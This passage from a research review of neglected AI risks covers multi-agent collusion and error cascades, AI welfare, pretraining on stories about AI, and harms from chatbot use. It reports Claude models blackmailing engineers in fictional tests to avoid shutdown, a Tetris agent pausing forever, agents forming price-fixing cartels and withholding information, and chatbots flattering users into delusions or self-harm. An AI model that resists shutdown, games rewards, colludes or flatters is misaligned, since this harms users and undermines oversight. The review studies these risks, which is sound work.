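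A brain-like system would learn from observing people without wanting to act like them. In Byrnes's example, seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream teaches an observer how to get ice cream but gives the observer no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. The system's wants would come from a reward function, which is code that scores how well things are going. Programmers have often written reward functions with loopholes, and one AI program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make an AI system care about people. He is working on this problem.

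#### Does the progress of language models refute him?

One objection is that if a much better design existed, somebody would have found it. Byrnes answered in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still open despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The conjecture dates from 1859, so the proof supports Byrnes's point that a solution can exist for generations before anyone finds it. The proof also counts against his prediction that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like search engines.

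The pace of AI development is a larger problem for that prediction. METR, an organisation that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Language models might therefore reach superintelligence before any other design matters.

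They might also discover the other design. Byrnes doubts they will, but says that such a discovery would hardly change his concern, because people would still have to deal with the new system. It could even make the danger arrive sooner.

Some evidence supports Byrnes's view. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in July in which AI struggled to get better at a complex board game through experience. People learn this way easily, and Byrnes considers the ability essential. Epoch AI notes that AI able to learn unfamiliar tasks as it went along would be harder to assess for dangerous abilities before release, which also worries Byrnes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work at OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks there than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. These results show weaknesses in current models, but they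 can't show that the weaknesses are permanent.

Someone who doubts Byrnes's forecast of a new AI design can still accept part of his research agenda. He expects language models to become more dangerous as they get more of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and less from human text. Research on how rewards shape an AI system's motives would therefore be useful whether or not the new design appears. The case for studying the brain's reward system depends much more on that design appearing.

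### Preparing society for ordinary disasters

Alignment research would do little to stop a criminal from misusing an obedient AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an October 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that governments spend far too little on protecting society from such dangers. They also think warnings of human extinction draw attention away from better-supported risks.

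Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is pandemics. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations expert panels had made since 2009, and even after COVID they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one.

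Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state. Companies can manage their losses from everyday attacks, but they have little reason to pay for protection against a collapse of the whole internet, since most of the damage would fall on others. The insurance market Lloyd's of London does not cover severe state-backed attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor say security researchers hardly study catastrophes on this scale, with or without AI.

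Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about attention on two events. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made few headlines. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that his resignation and predictions drew orders of magnitude more attention than the break-in. They note that people worry about AI when asked, but only about half a percent of respondents in Gallup polls name AI or computer technology as the most important issue. They argue that a hack that harms no ordinary person can't overcome this indifference the way a threat to everyone's life can.

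The evidence that governments neglect preparation is strong, and the Singapore Consensus gave preparation more weight by adding societal resilience as a separate area. The evidence for crowding out is much weaker. Coxon's resignation got more coverage than the break-in, but this doesn't show that the resignation took coverage or money from anything else. It may have made politicians more willing to pay for cyber defence. Comparing budgets and proposed laws from before and after September 2026 would be a better test.

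#### Their case against existential risk, and a reply

Narayanan and Kapoor think warnings of extinction are sincere but mistaken. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. They expect even very capable AI to spread slowly through the economy. In their view, AI amplifies weaknesses society already has, so fixing those weaknesses is a better remedy than alignment.

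They also doubt that AI will improve itself explosively, because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. A formula known as Amdahl's law makes this precise. If AI makes a share *p* of research *s* times faster and the rest stays the same:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI makes half of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If it does the same for 90% of the work, research goes about nine times as fast.

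The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that the remaining bottlenecks will keep limiting AI R&D. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he stresses that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks AI that improves itself this quickly would probably kill everyone. His reply seriously challenges their forecast, but a doubling of the pace fits both views. The formula gives that result when half the work takes almost no time and the other half takes as long as before, but the doubling could also be an early point on a much steeper curve. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which is more likely.

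The two sides can agree on many defences even if neither persuades the other. For example, securing a hospital's computers makes them harder for both criminals and autonomous AI agents to attack. The two sides disagree more about work that matters only if AI becomes far more capable than people. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of that happening might still want to fund this work, because defences that stop today's hackers would do little against such a system.

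### Harm to AI systems themselves

The most common argument for AI welfare starts from uncertainty about sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic chance some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. People usually object to cruelty to an animal without demanding proof that it can suffer, so a realistic chance may also be enough to justify some care toward AI.

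Even a small chance that AI systems can suffer could be important because there could be so many of them. If there were a 1% chance that a billion running copies could suffer, the expected number of sufferers would be 10 million. But with enough copies, this calculation gives an alarming answer for almost any possibility that nobody can rule out. It also gives no guidance on what would help. For example, ending a conversation might spare an AI system distress, deprive it of something it values, or make no difference to it.

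Sceptics question whether AI consciousness is a realistic possibility. A language model trained on human writing will produce sentences about pain because people write them, so its reports about itself are poor evidence. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case making software more capable would not bring it closer to being conscious. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay whose two writers disclaim any expertise in AI, gives little credence to AI consciousness. It adds that talk of "model welfare" gives critics an excuse to dismiss the real dangers of software, which can do terrible damage without being aware of anything.

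Byrnes's account of language models strengthens the first objection, because it implies that their human-like talk comes mostly from imitation. The objection would be weaker against the AI he expects. A system that learned as a brain does, driven by something like pleasure and pain, would more plausibly be sentient even if it never spoke about its feelings.

Among the leading AI companies, Anthropic has done the most about AI welfare. It announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, it had the non-profit Eleos AI Research assess the model's welfare, largely by interviewing the model. In August it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and in November it promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the models it had publicly released. Its constitution for Claude, published in January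 2026, treats Claude's moral status as an open question.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, because people would become attached to it and campaign for its rights.

Research institutes have tried to make the question of AI consciousness more measurable. In January 2026, Rethink Priorities published a model that combines evidence under several competing theories of consciousness. Using it, the institute found that the evidence weighed against consciousness in 2024 language models, but not decisively.

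Very few people work on any of this, and the US federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined don't address it. Cheap, reversible steps such as preserving old models are easy to defend while the chance of AI sentience is so uncertain. Granting AI systems legal rights would be much harder to justify, because a mistake could limit people's ability to shut down a dangerous system. The research most likely to change which steps are justified would look for signs of sentience in how a system works, without relying on what it has learned to write about itself.

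## Experiments on groups of AI agents and on training text about AI

AI developers mostly test their models one at a time, and two experts on the Delphi panel disagreed about whether making each agent safe also makes a group of them safe. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement. They can also test the suspicion that AI systems learn to misbehave from the many texts predicting that they will.

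### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the field has systematically underappreciated and understudied multi-agent risks. They give two reasons: groups of advanced agents are still rare, and even a single agent poses many unsolved problems.

They distinguish three types of failure. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. For example, the team trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, and the two failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. An assistant might book a table at every restaurant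 in town so that its user can decide later, leaving other diners without a table. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations.

### When every agent serves its owner faithfully

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an online service that many AI assistants share. If too many of them send requests as fast as they can, the service slows down for everyone. The table below gives invented numbers for the tasks that two assistants, A and B, each complete per minute, with A's number first.

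| | B holds back | B floods the service |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A floods the service | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A can complete 8 tasks instead of 6 by flooding the service. If B floods it, A can complete 3 instead of 2 by flooding it too. Flooding is therefore better for each owner whatever the other's assistant does. Both assistants flood the service and complete 3 tasks each, although each would have completed 6 if both had held back.

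Neither assistant has a hidden aim, and each would look diligent and helpful if tested alone. The remedy lies outside the assistants, for example in a limit on requests per user. Willis and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages, competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and accidentally knocked some of them offline.

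The result could change if A and B run on the same model. An assistant that expects the other to make the same choice has only two possible outcomes, 6 each or 3 each, so it should hold back. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, and it could also do harm, since two sellers could use it to keep prices high.

### Price collusion

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Suppose each earns 10 per period at high prices and 6 at competitive ones, and that a seller who undercuts the other earns 15 once, after which both charge competitive prices forever. If a seller values each period's profit at a fraction *δ* of the previous period's, keeping prices high pays when:

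10 ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ 15 + 6*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

This simplifies to *δ* ≥ 5/9, so only fairly patient sellers collude.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent repeatedly set a price and saw its own sales and profit, but didn't know how demand worked. The prompts told the agents to maximise profit over a long or short horizon, which made them patient or short-sighted.

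| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents charged roughly competitive prices, as the theory predicts. Differences in patience or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5-mini, the main results held. The agents also responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so a firm might reduce the problem by including such instructions.

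These results suggest that collusion is a real danger in markets with several different sellers, but that it breaks down easily. However, newer models may collude more openly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models competing in a simulated business to start price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An agent that proposes a cartel outright doesn't need rivals to interpret its prices, so differences between sellers may protect customers less than they did in Keppo's experiment.

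### Shared resources and free help

Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups. They asked three small commercial models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to write strategies for simple games, and told them to be either selfish or public-spirited. The same models then turned the strategies into code, which let the team run games with up to 256 agents.

In one game, agents harvest a resource that regrows, such as a forest, for 20 rounds. If every agent takes 2 units per round, each collects 40 in total. If every agent takes 4 in the first round, the forest never recovers.

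The team also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions chosen by users whose assistants earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low. The rules of the forest game help to explain why. If one of four agents takes a double share from a full forest, the forest is about 16% smaller at the start of the next round, so the greedy agent soon suffers too. With 64 agents, the forest shrinks by less than 1%, but the greedy agent still doubles its harvest.

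Part of the result therefore comes from the game and would probably hold for any users who copied what worked. The choice of model also mattered, because groups playing one model's strategies did substantially better than groups playing another's. In GovSim, an earlier test of 15 models that Hammond and colleagues describe, the best models kept a shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

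*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that more capable models do not always cooperate better. The researchers built an environment in which agents lost nothing by helping one another, and told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out whether the agents were unable or unwilling to help, the researchers automated one side of their communication. They found that several capable models withheld information, although they gained nothing by it.

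Both OpenAI models are from early 2025, so the percentages may be out of date. The result still counts against Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will tend to fade as AI systems become more capable. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier experiments, in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

### Errors that spread

A group can also fail because its members accept one another's mistakes, and how far an error spreads depends on how they are connected. Suppose each agent catches 20% of the errors it receives and passes on the rest. In a chain of five agents, an error has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of getting through. But if the same agents each send their work to two others, the number of errors grows by a factor of 1.6 on average at each step, so one error becomes about 10 after five steps.

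*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports this kind of amplification in groups of language models. The groups were better at filtering out unrelated mistakes, but when agents kept reusing one another's text, a single false statement could become the group's consensus. Deliberate attacks can spread in the same way. Microsoft found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious instructions in a simulated marketplace. In its later tests on networks of agents, single malicious messages spread even among frontier models such as GPT-5.

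However, tests of individual agents can reveal a lot about the group. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined the measurements according to how the agents were connected. The experiments covered three base models and six ways of organising the group. Predictions of which conditions would let the most errors through had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation for a simpler statistical method was 0.47.

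So the two Delphi panellists were both partly right. Better agents do make better groups, and developers can predict much of what will go wrong if they know how the agents are connected. They can't predict it by testing an agent alone, without knowing which other agents it will meet.

### From the laboratory to millions of agents

Experimenters can change one thing at a time, which is almost impossible in a real market. Keppo and colleagues could show that patience affects prices by varying it while keeping everything else the same. They used a laboratory because companies began using language models to set prices only recently, so there is little public data.

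Laboratory experiments can't measure how often these failures happen outside the laboratory. Real agents work among contracts, reputations, spending limits and people who complain, and most experiments leave these out. These constraints could make a real group safer than a simulated one, but real agents can also do things that experimenters didn't think to allow.

A particular problem is that results from small groups may not hold for larger ones. In Keppo's experiment, three sellers charged more than two did, but five charged almost the competitive price, so a researcher who had stopped at three would have predicted the wrong trend. In the games that Willis and colleagues studied, larger groups did worse. More agents may therefore protect customers from collusion but make it harder to preserve a shared resource, and nobody can predict what a million agents will do without knowing which kind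 of situation they are in.

The experiments also differ in how closely they match present use. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most groups of agents today are teams working for one person or organisation. Failures to help and errors that spread between agents already matter for such teams. Conflicts over shared resources will matter more once agents with different owners meet regularly.

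### Threats and extreme harm

Some researchers worry about conflict on a much larger scale, between AI systems that control weapons or big parts of an economy. In 2020, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering, wrote a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between such systems. Clifton is one of Hammond's co-authors.

Extortion shows how conflict could become so destructive. Suppose the target would lose 10 by giving in to a demand and 1,000 if the threat were carried out. The target does better by giving in if it thinks the chance of the threat being carried out is above 1%. If it would lose 100,000 instead, a chance above 0.01% is enough. An agent that makes threats therefore has a reason to threaten the worst harm it can.

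An agent that threatens harm to get what it wants would rather not carry out the threat, since that gains it nothing. But to make the threat believable, it might commit to carrying it out automatically if the target refuses. If the target has also committed never to give in, the harm happens even though both sides would have preferred to avoid it. More capable AI could make this worse by finding new things to threaten and more reliable ways to commit.

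The same abilities could also prevent conflict. People often fight because they can't trust each other to keep an agreement, and AI systems might be able to prove that they will keep theirs. If others know that a system refuses all demands, they also have little reason to threaten it. It is hard to say whether these abilities would prevent more conflict than they cause.

Experiments offer little support for the claim that AI agents could cause extreme harm, which rests almost entirely on argument. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 war game in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five models escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. That is a good reason to keep language models away from military decisions, but it doesn't show that they would practise extortion or commit themselves to carrying out terrible threats.

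### How far safety work has taken this up

Research on agent safety now routinely covers multi-agent risks, although only nine US federal documents mention them. Casper and Mindermann make "multi-agent stability" one of the ten principles in the companion report they published with the Singapore Consensus. They advise organisations to test how agents behave together even if each has passed its own tests. They also describe the principle as one of the most recently developed and list the governance of multi-agent systems among the open problems.

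Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint funding call in June for up to $10 million of research, with partners including the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The call covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of large networks, the systems that agents use to identify and trust one another, and ways to monitor populations of agents. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven reports that Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, sees a new class of risk in agents that act without human oversight and follow other agents' instructions.

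Extreme conflict gets much less of this attention. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a category for multi-agent risks that includes collusion, cascading failures, leaks of private information and agents working at cross-purposes, but not extortion. The Singapore companion report concentrates on accidents, attacks and misuse, and excludes agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals. Hammond and colleagues cover extortion, threats and automated deterrence, but they chose examples smaller in scale than existential catastrophe. General multi-agent risk is much less neglected than it was in early 2025. Conflict between very powerful systems still seems neglected if one finds the argument plausible, although it is hard to study with current agents.

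### Do predictions of misbehaving AI come true?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI scheming. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like the AIs described in that text.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, drew attention to this possibility in March 2025 with *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Turner called for small experiments first, then larger ones at an AI company if the early results supported the idea. The hypothesis implies that safety researchers' own warnings could contribute to the problem.

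#### Four models with different reading

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than current commercial models have. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, which cut about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

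The team then asked the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the AI's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The team wrote no documents about the situations in the rest, to see whether any effect would extend to those situations.

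| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good AI had a large effect that carried over to situations the documents did not cover, while stories of bad AI had a small effect that did not carry over. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% may partly reflect a model with no clear leaning.

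Removing text about AI lowered both scores considerably, which gives Turner's hypothesis better support. But the blocklist removed neutral and favourable text along with the gloomy predictions. The filtered model may have done better because its training text contained less about what an AI might gain from deception, rather than because that text portrayed AI more favourably. The team also trained each model only once because of the cost, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

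#### What survives later training

The main objection is that pretraining has little effect on the final model. Developers then train the model on example conversations and on judgements of its answers by people or other models, which could outweigh whatever it learned from science fiction.

Tice and colleagues tested this by giving all four models the same further training, with about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added stories of good AI. The benefit therefore lasted through the further training, though scores on tests of general ability were 2 to 4 percentage points lower.

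The harm was less durable. After the further training, the model with added stories of bad AI behaved better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. But when they added such stories only near the end of pretraining, misalignment increased and the increase lasted, so the timing of the text may matter as much as its content.

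None of this training resembled the long reinforcement learning that AI companies now use. Experiments at Anthropic come closer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that Claude's safety training had not covered such situations, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

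The team then trained models on invented stories in which AI systems behaved admirably. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator explaining the character's reasons, and they weren't about blackmail. Training on the stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 of the stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

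Kutasov and colleagues also found that such gains survived reinforcement learning. But this test used the documents about Claude's principles, and the reinforcement learning was meant to make the model less harmful. The result doesn't show whether the gains would last through months of training on programming tasks in which cheating sometimes earns a reward. The team doesn't claim that its methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in such training.

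#### Good stories help, but do bad ones hurt?

Both studies show that text about well-behaved AI improves a model's behaviour, at least on tests like these. They don't show that gloomy text caused much of the misbehaviour in commercial models, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

Anthropic has claimed more than this evidence supports. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company attributes Claude's blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The paper says only that the model most likely learned such expectations from science fiction. Turner is more cautious, calling self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction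 could be a problem*.

A better test would keep the amount of text about AI the same and vary only whether it was gloomy or hopeful, using larger models that then went through a company's full training. Some people have suggested keeping discussions of misaligned AI away from the programs that collect training data, but the results so far give little reason to do so. The model trained on all the usual gloomy text plus stories of good AI behaved far better than the model trained on data from which Tice and colleagues had removed most text about AI. Anthropic has used methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, although the hypothesis behind them remains uncertain.

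## Observations of people using deployed AI

By late 2025, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so researchers can look for some harms in everyday use instead of recreating them in a laboratory. Three hypotheses about neglected risks rest mostly on observations of everyday use: that chatbots reinforce delusions and thoughts of self-harm, that people let AI make judgements for them and lose skills, and that people's writing and opinions become more alike.

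There is some real evidence for all three harms. It is much less clear how common they are, or how much of them AI causes, because most studies observe people who chose to use it. In the most useful randomised trial so far, people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, though loneliness is a related harm and not one of the three.

### Delusions and self-harm

The usual explanation for delusions is sycophancy, which can mislead people even if everything the chatbot writes is true. For example, a man might think there is a 10% chance that his neighbour is spying on him. He describes his week to a chatbot, which picks out five unrelated details that would each be twice as likely if the neighbour were a spy, and leaves out the details that point against it. If he assumes that the chatbot chose fairly, he should now put the chance at 78%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional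 Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model of this kind of process, in which sycophancy misleads even a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) call delusional thinking an underexplored risk of chatbots. They obtained 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who had reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label each message. The model's labels matched those of human reviewers nearly as well as the reviewers' labels matched each other.

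About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Chatbots usually acknowledged the feelings of users who disclosed suicidal thoughts, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

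These conversations show in detail how a chatbot can take part in a delusion. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, some had already appeared in news stories, and Moore and colleagues left out conversations without signs of delusion. The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots flattered users in 75% of messages even when those users stayed well, the 80% figure would do little to explain why these 19 became ill.

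#### From a percentage to a number of people

Only AI companies can see enough conversations to estimate how many users are in trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of weekly users who show each of several warning signs. The last column of the table below assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
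|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

The first two rows give the number of people who may be in a crisis, whatever caused it. Roughly 1 in 300 people worldwide has schizophrenia, according to the World Health Organization, which would be more than 2 million people in a random group of 800 million. ChatGPT's users aren't a random group, and most people with schizophrenia are not in an acute crisis in any given week. But we would expect many users to be in crisis even if chatbots had no effect on mental health. To show that ChatGPT adds to the number, OpenAI would need the rate among similar people who don't use it.

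The detection system also makes mistakes, which matter a great deal when the condition is rare. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 500 are in crisis. The system finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, about 300 people. It would report 700 cases, or 0.07% of users, and 43% of those cases would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

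OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. The estimate measures whether the model followed the company's own rules, but outsiders can't tell whether fewer users came to harm because they have neither the conversations nor the users' medical histories.

### Handing over judgement

Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, and colleagues including Duvenaud looked for milder problems in a much larger sample. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a conversation in which Claude wrote all of a user's messages to a romantic partner could distort the user's actions, because the messages might not express what the user felt.

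The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. These would involve fewer than 76,000 people, since one person may have many.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential for harm had been realised, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. These figures probably miss many cases, because users who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so. But the ratings could also overstate severity. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model could often confuse moderate cases with severe ones and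 still score this well.

The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Because software development makes up about 40% of use, an average over all conversations understates the risk in subjects like relationships.

Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential positively more often than average, so training on users' approval may encourage more of them. Among conversations with user feedback, such problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who left feedback could explain the increase.

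### Losing skills

According to *Brainrot*, skill loss is one of the harms that safety work overlooks. People can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who have satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. Skill loss is more dangerous when people need the skill to notice that the AI is wrong.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) is one of the few studies of experienced professionals. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI. In these unaided examinations, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma was 22.4% in the three months after the AI was introduced, down from 28.4% in the three months before. The comparison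 included 1,443 unaided examinations across both periods.

If AI caused that drop, it weakened experienced doctors' performance within months. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. The doctors used an image-recognition system, and skills may fade differently with chatbots.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) provides stronger causal evidence from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The experiment suggests that a product's design can matter as much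 as whether people use it, although it showed students failing to gain a skill rather than losing one.

We don't know whether either effect lasts. A doctor might recover after a few weeks without AI, or might never get the chance to practise without it again.

### Writing and opinions that become more alike

When millions of people ask a few models for ideas, each person may get a good suggestion, but many will get similar ones. Models then learn from text they helped write, which could narrow the range of ideas further.

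Giving everyone the same advice can be harmful even if the advice is good, because people's independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one adviser that is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. The adviser would have to be right about 98% of the time to match the independent majority.

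Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and gave some of them the option of using ideas from GPT-4 (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*). Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but a computer comparison showed that those stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, even though it made the collection less varied.

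Evidence from deployed systems is more limited. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analysed real conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions were released. They suggest a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them and then learn from the result. But a new version can also attract different users or change what people use it for, so the drops alone don't show that anyone's opinions changed.

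The case that safety work neglects this risk is mostly indirect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes "trajectory neglect", which seems to apply especially well to sameness among AI answers, because a tester who reads one answer at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

### Separating cause from correlation

Gallup's survey of young people, published in November 2026, shows why observing users is not enough. Gallup interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. The samples in 14 of the countries were not random, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), so these percentages may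 not hold for young people in general.

Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness than other young people, after adjustment for other factors. If 25% of the others were very lonely, for example, about 36% of the companion users would be, so the share of very lonely people would rise by less than 70%.

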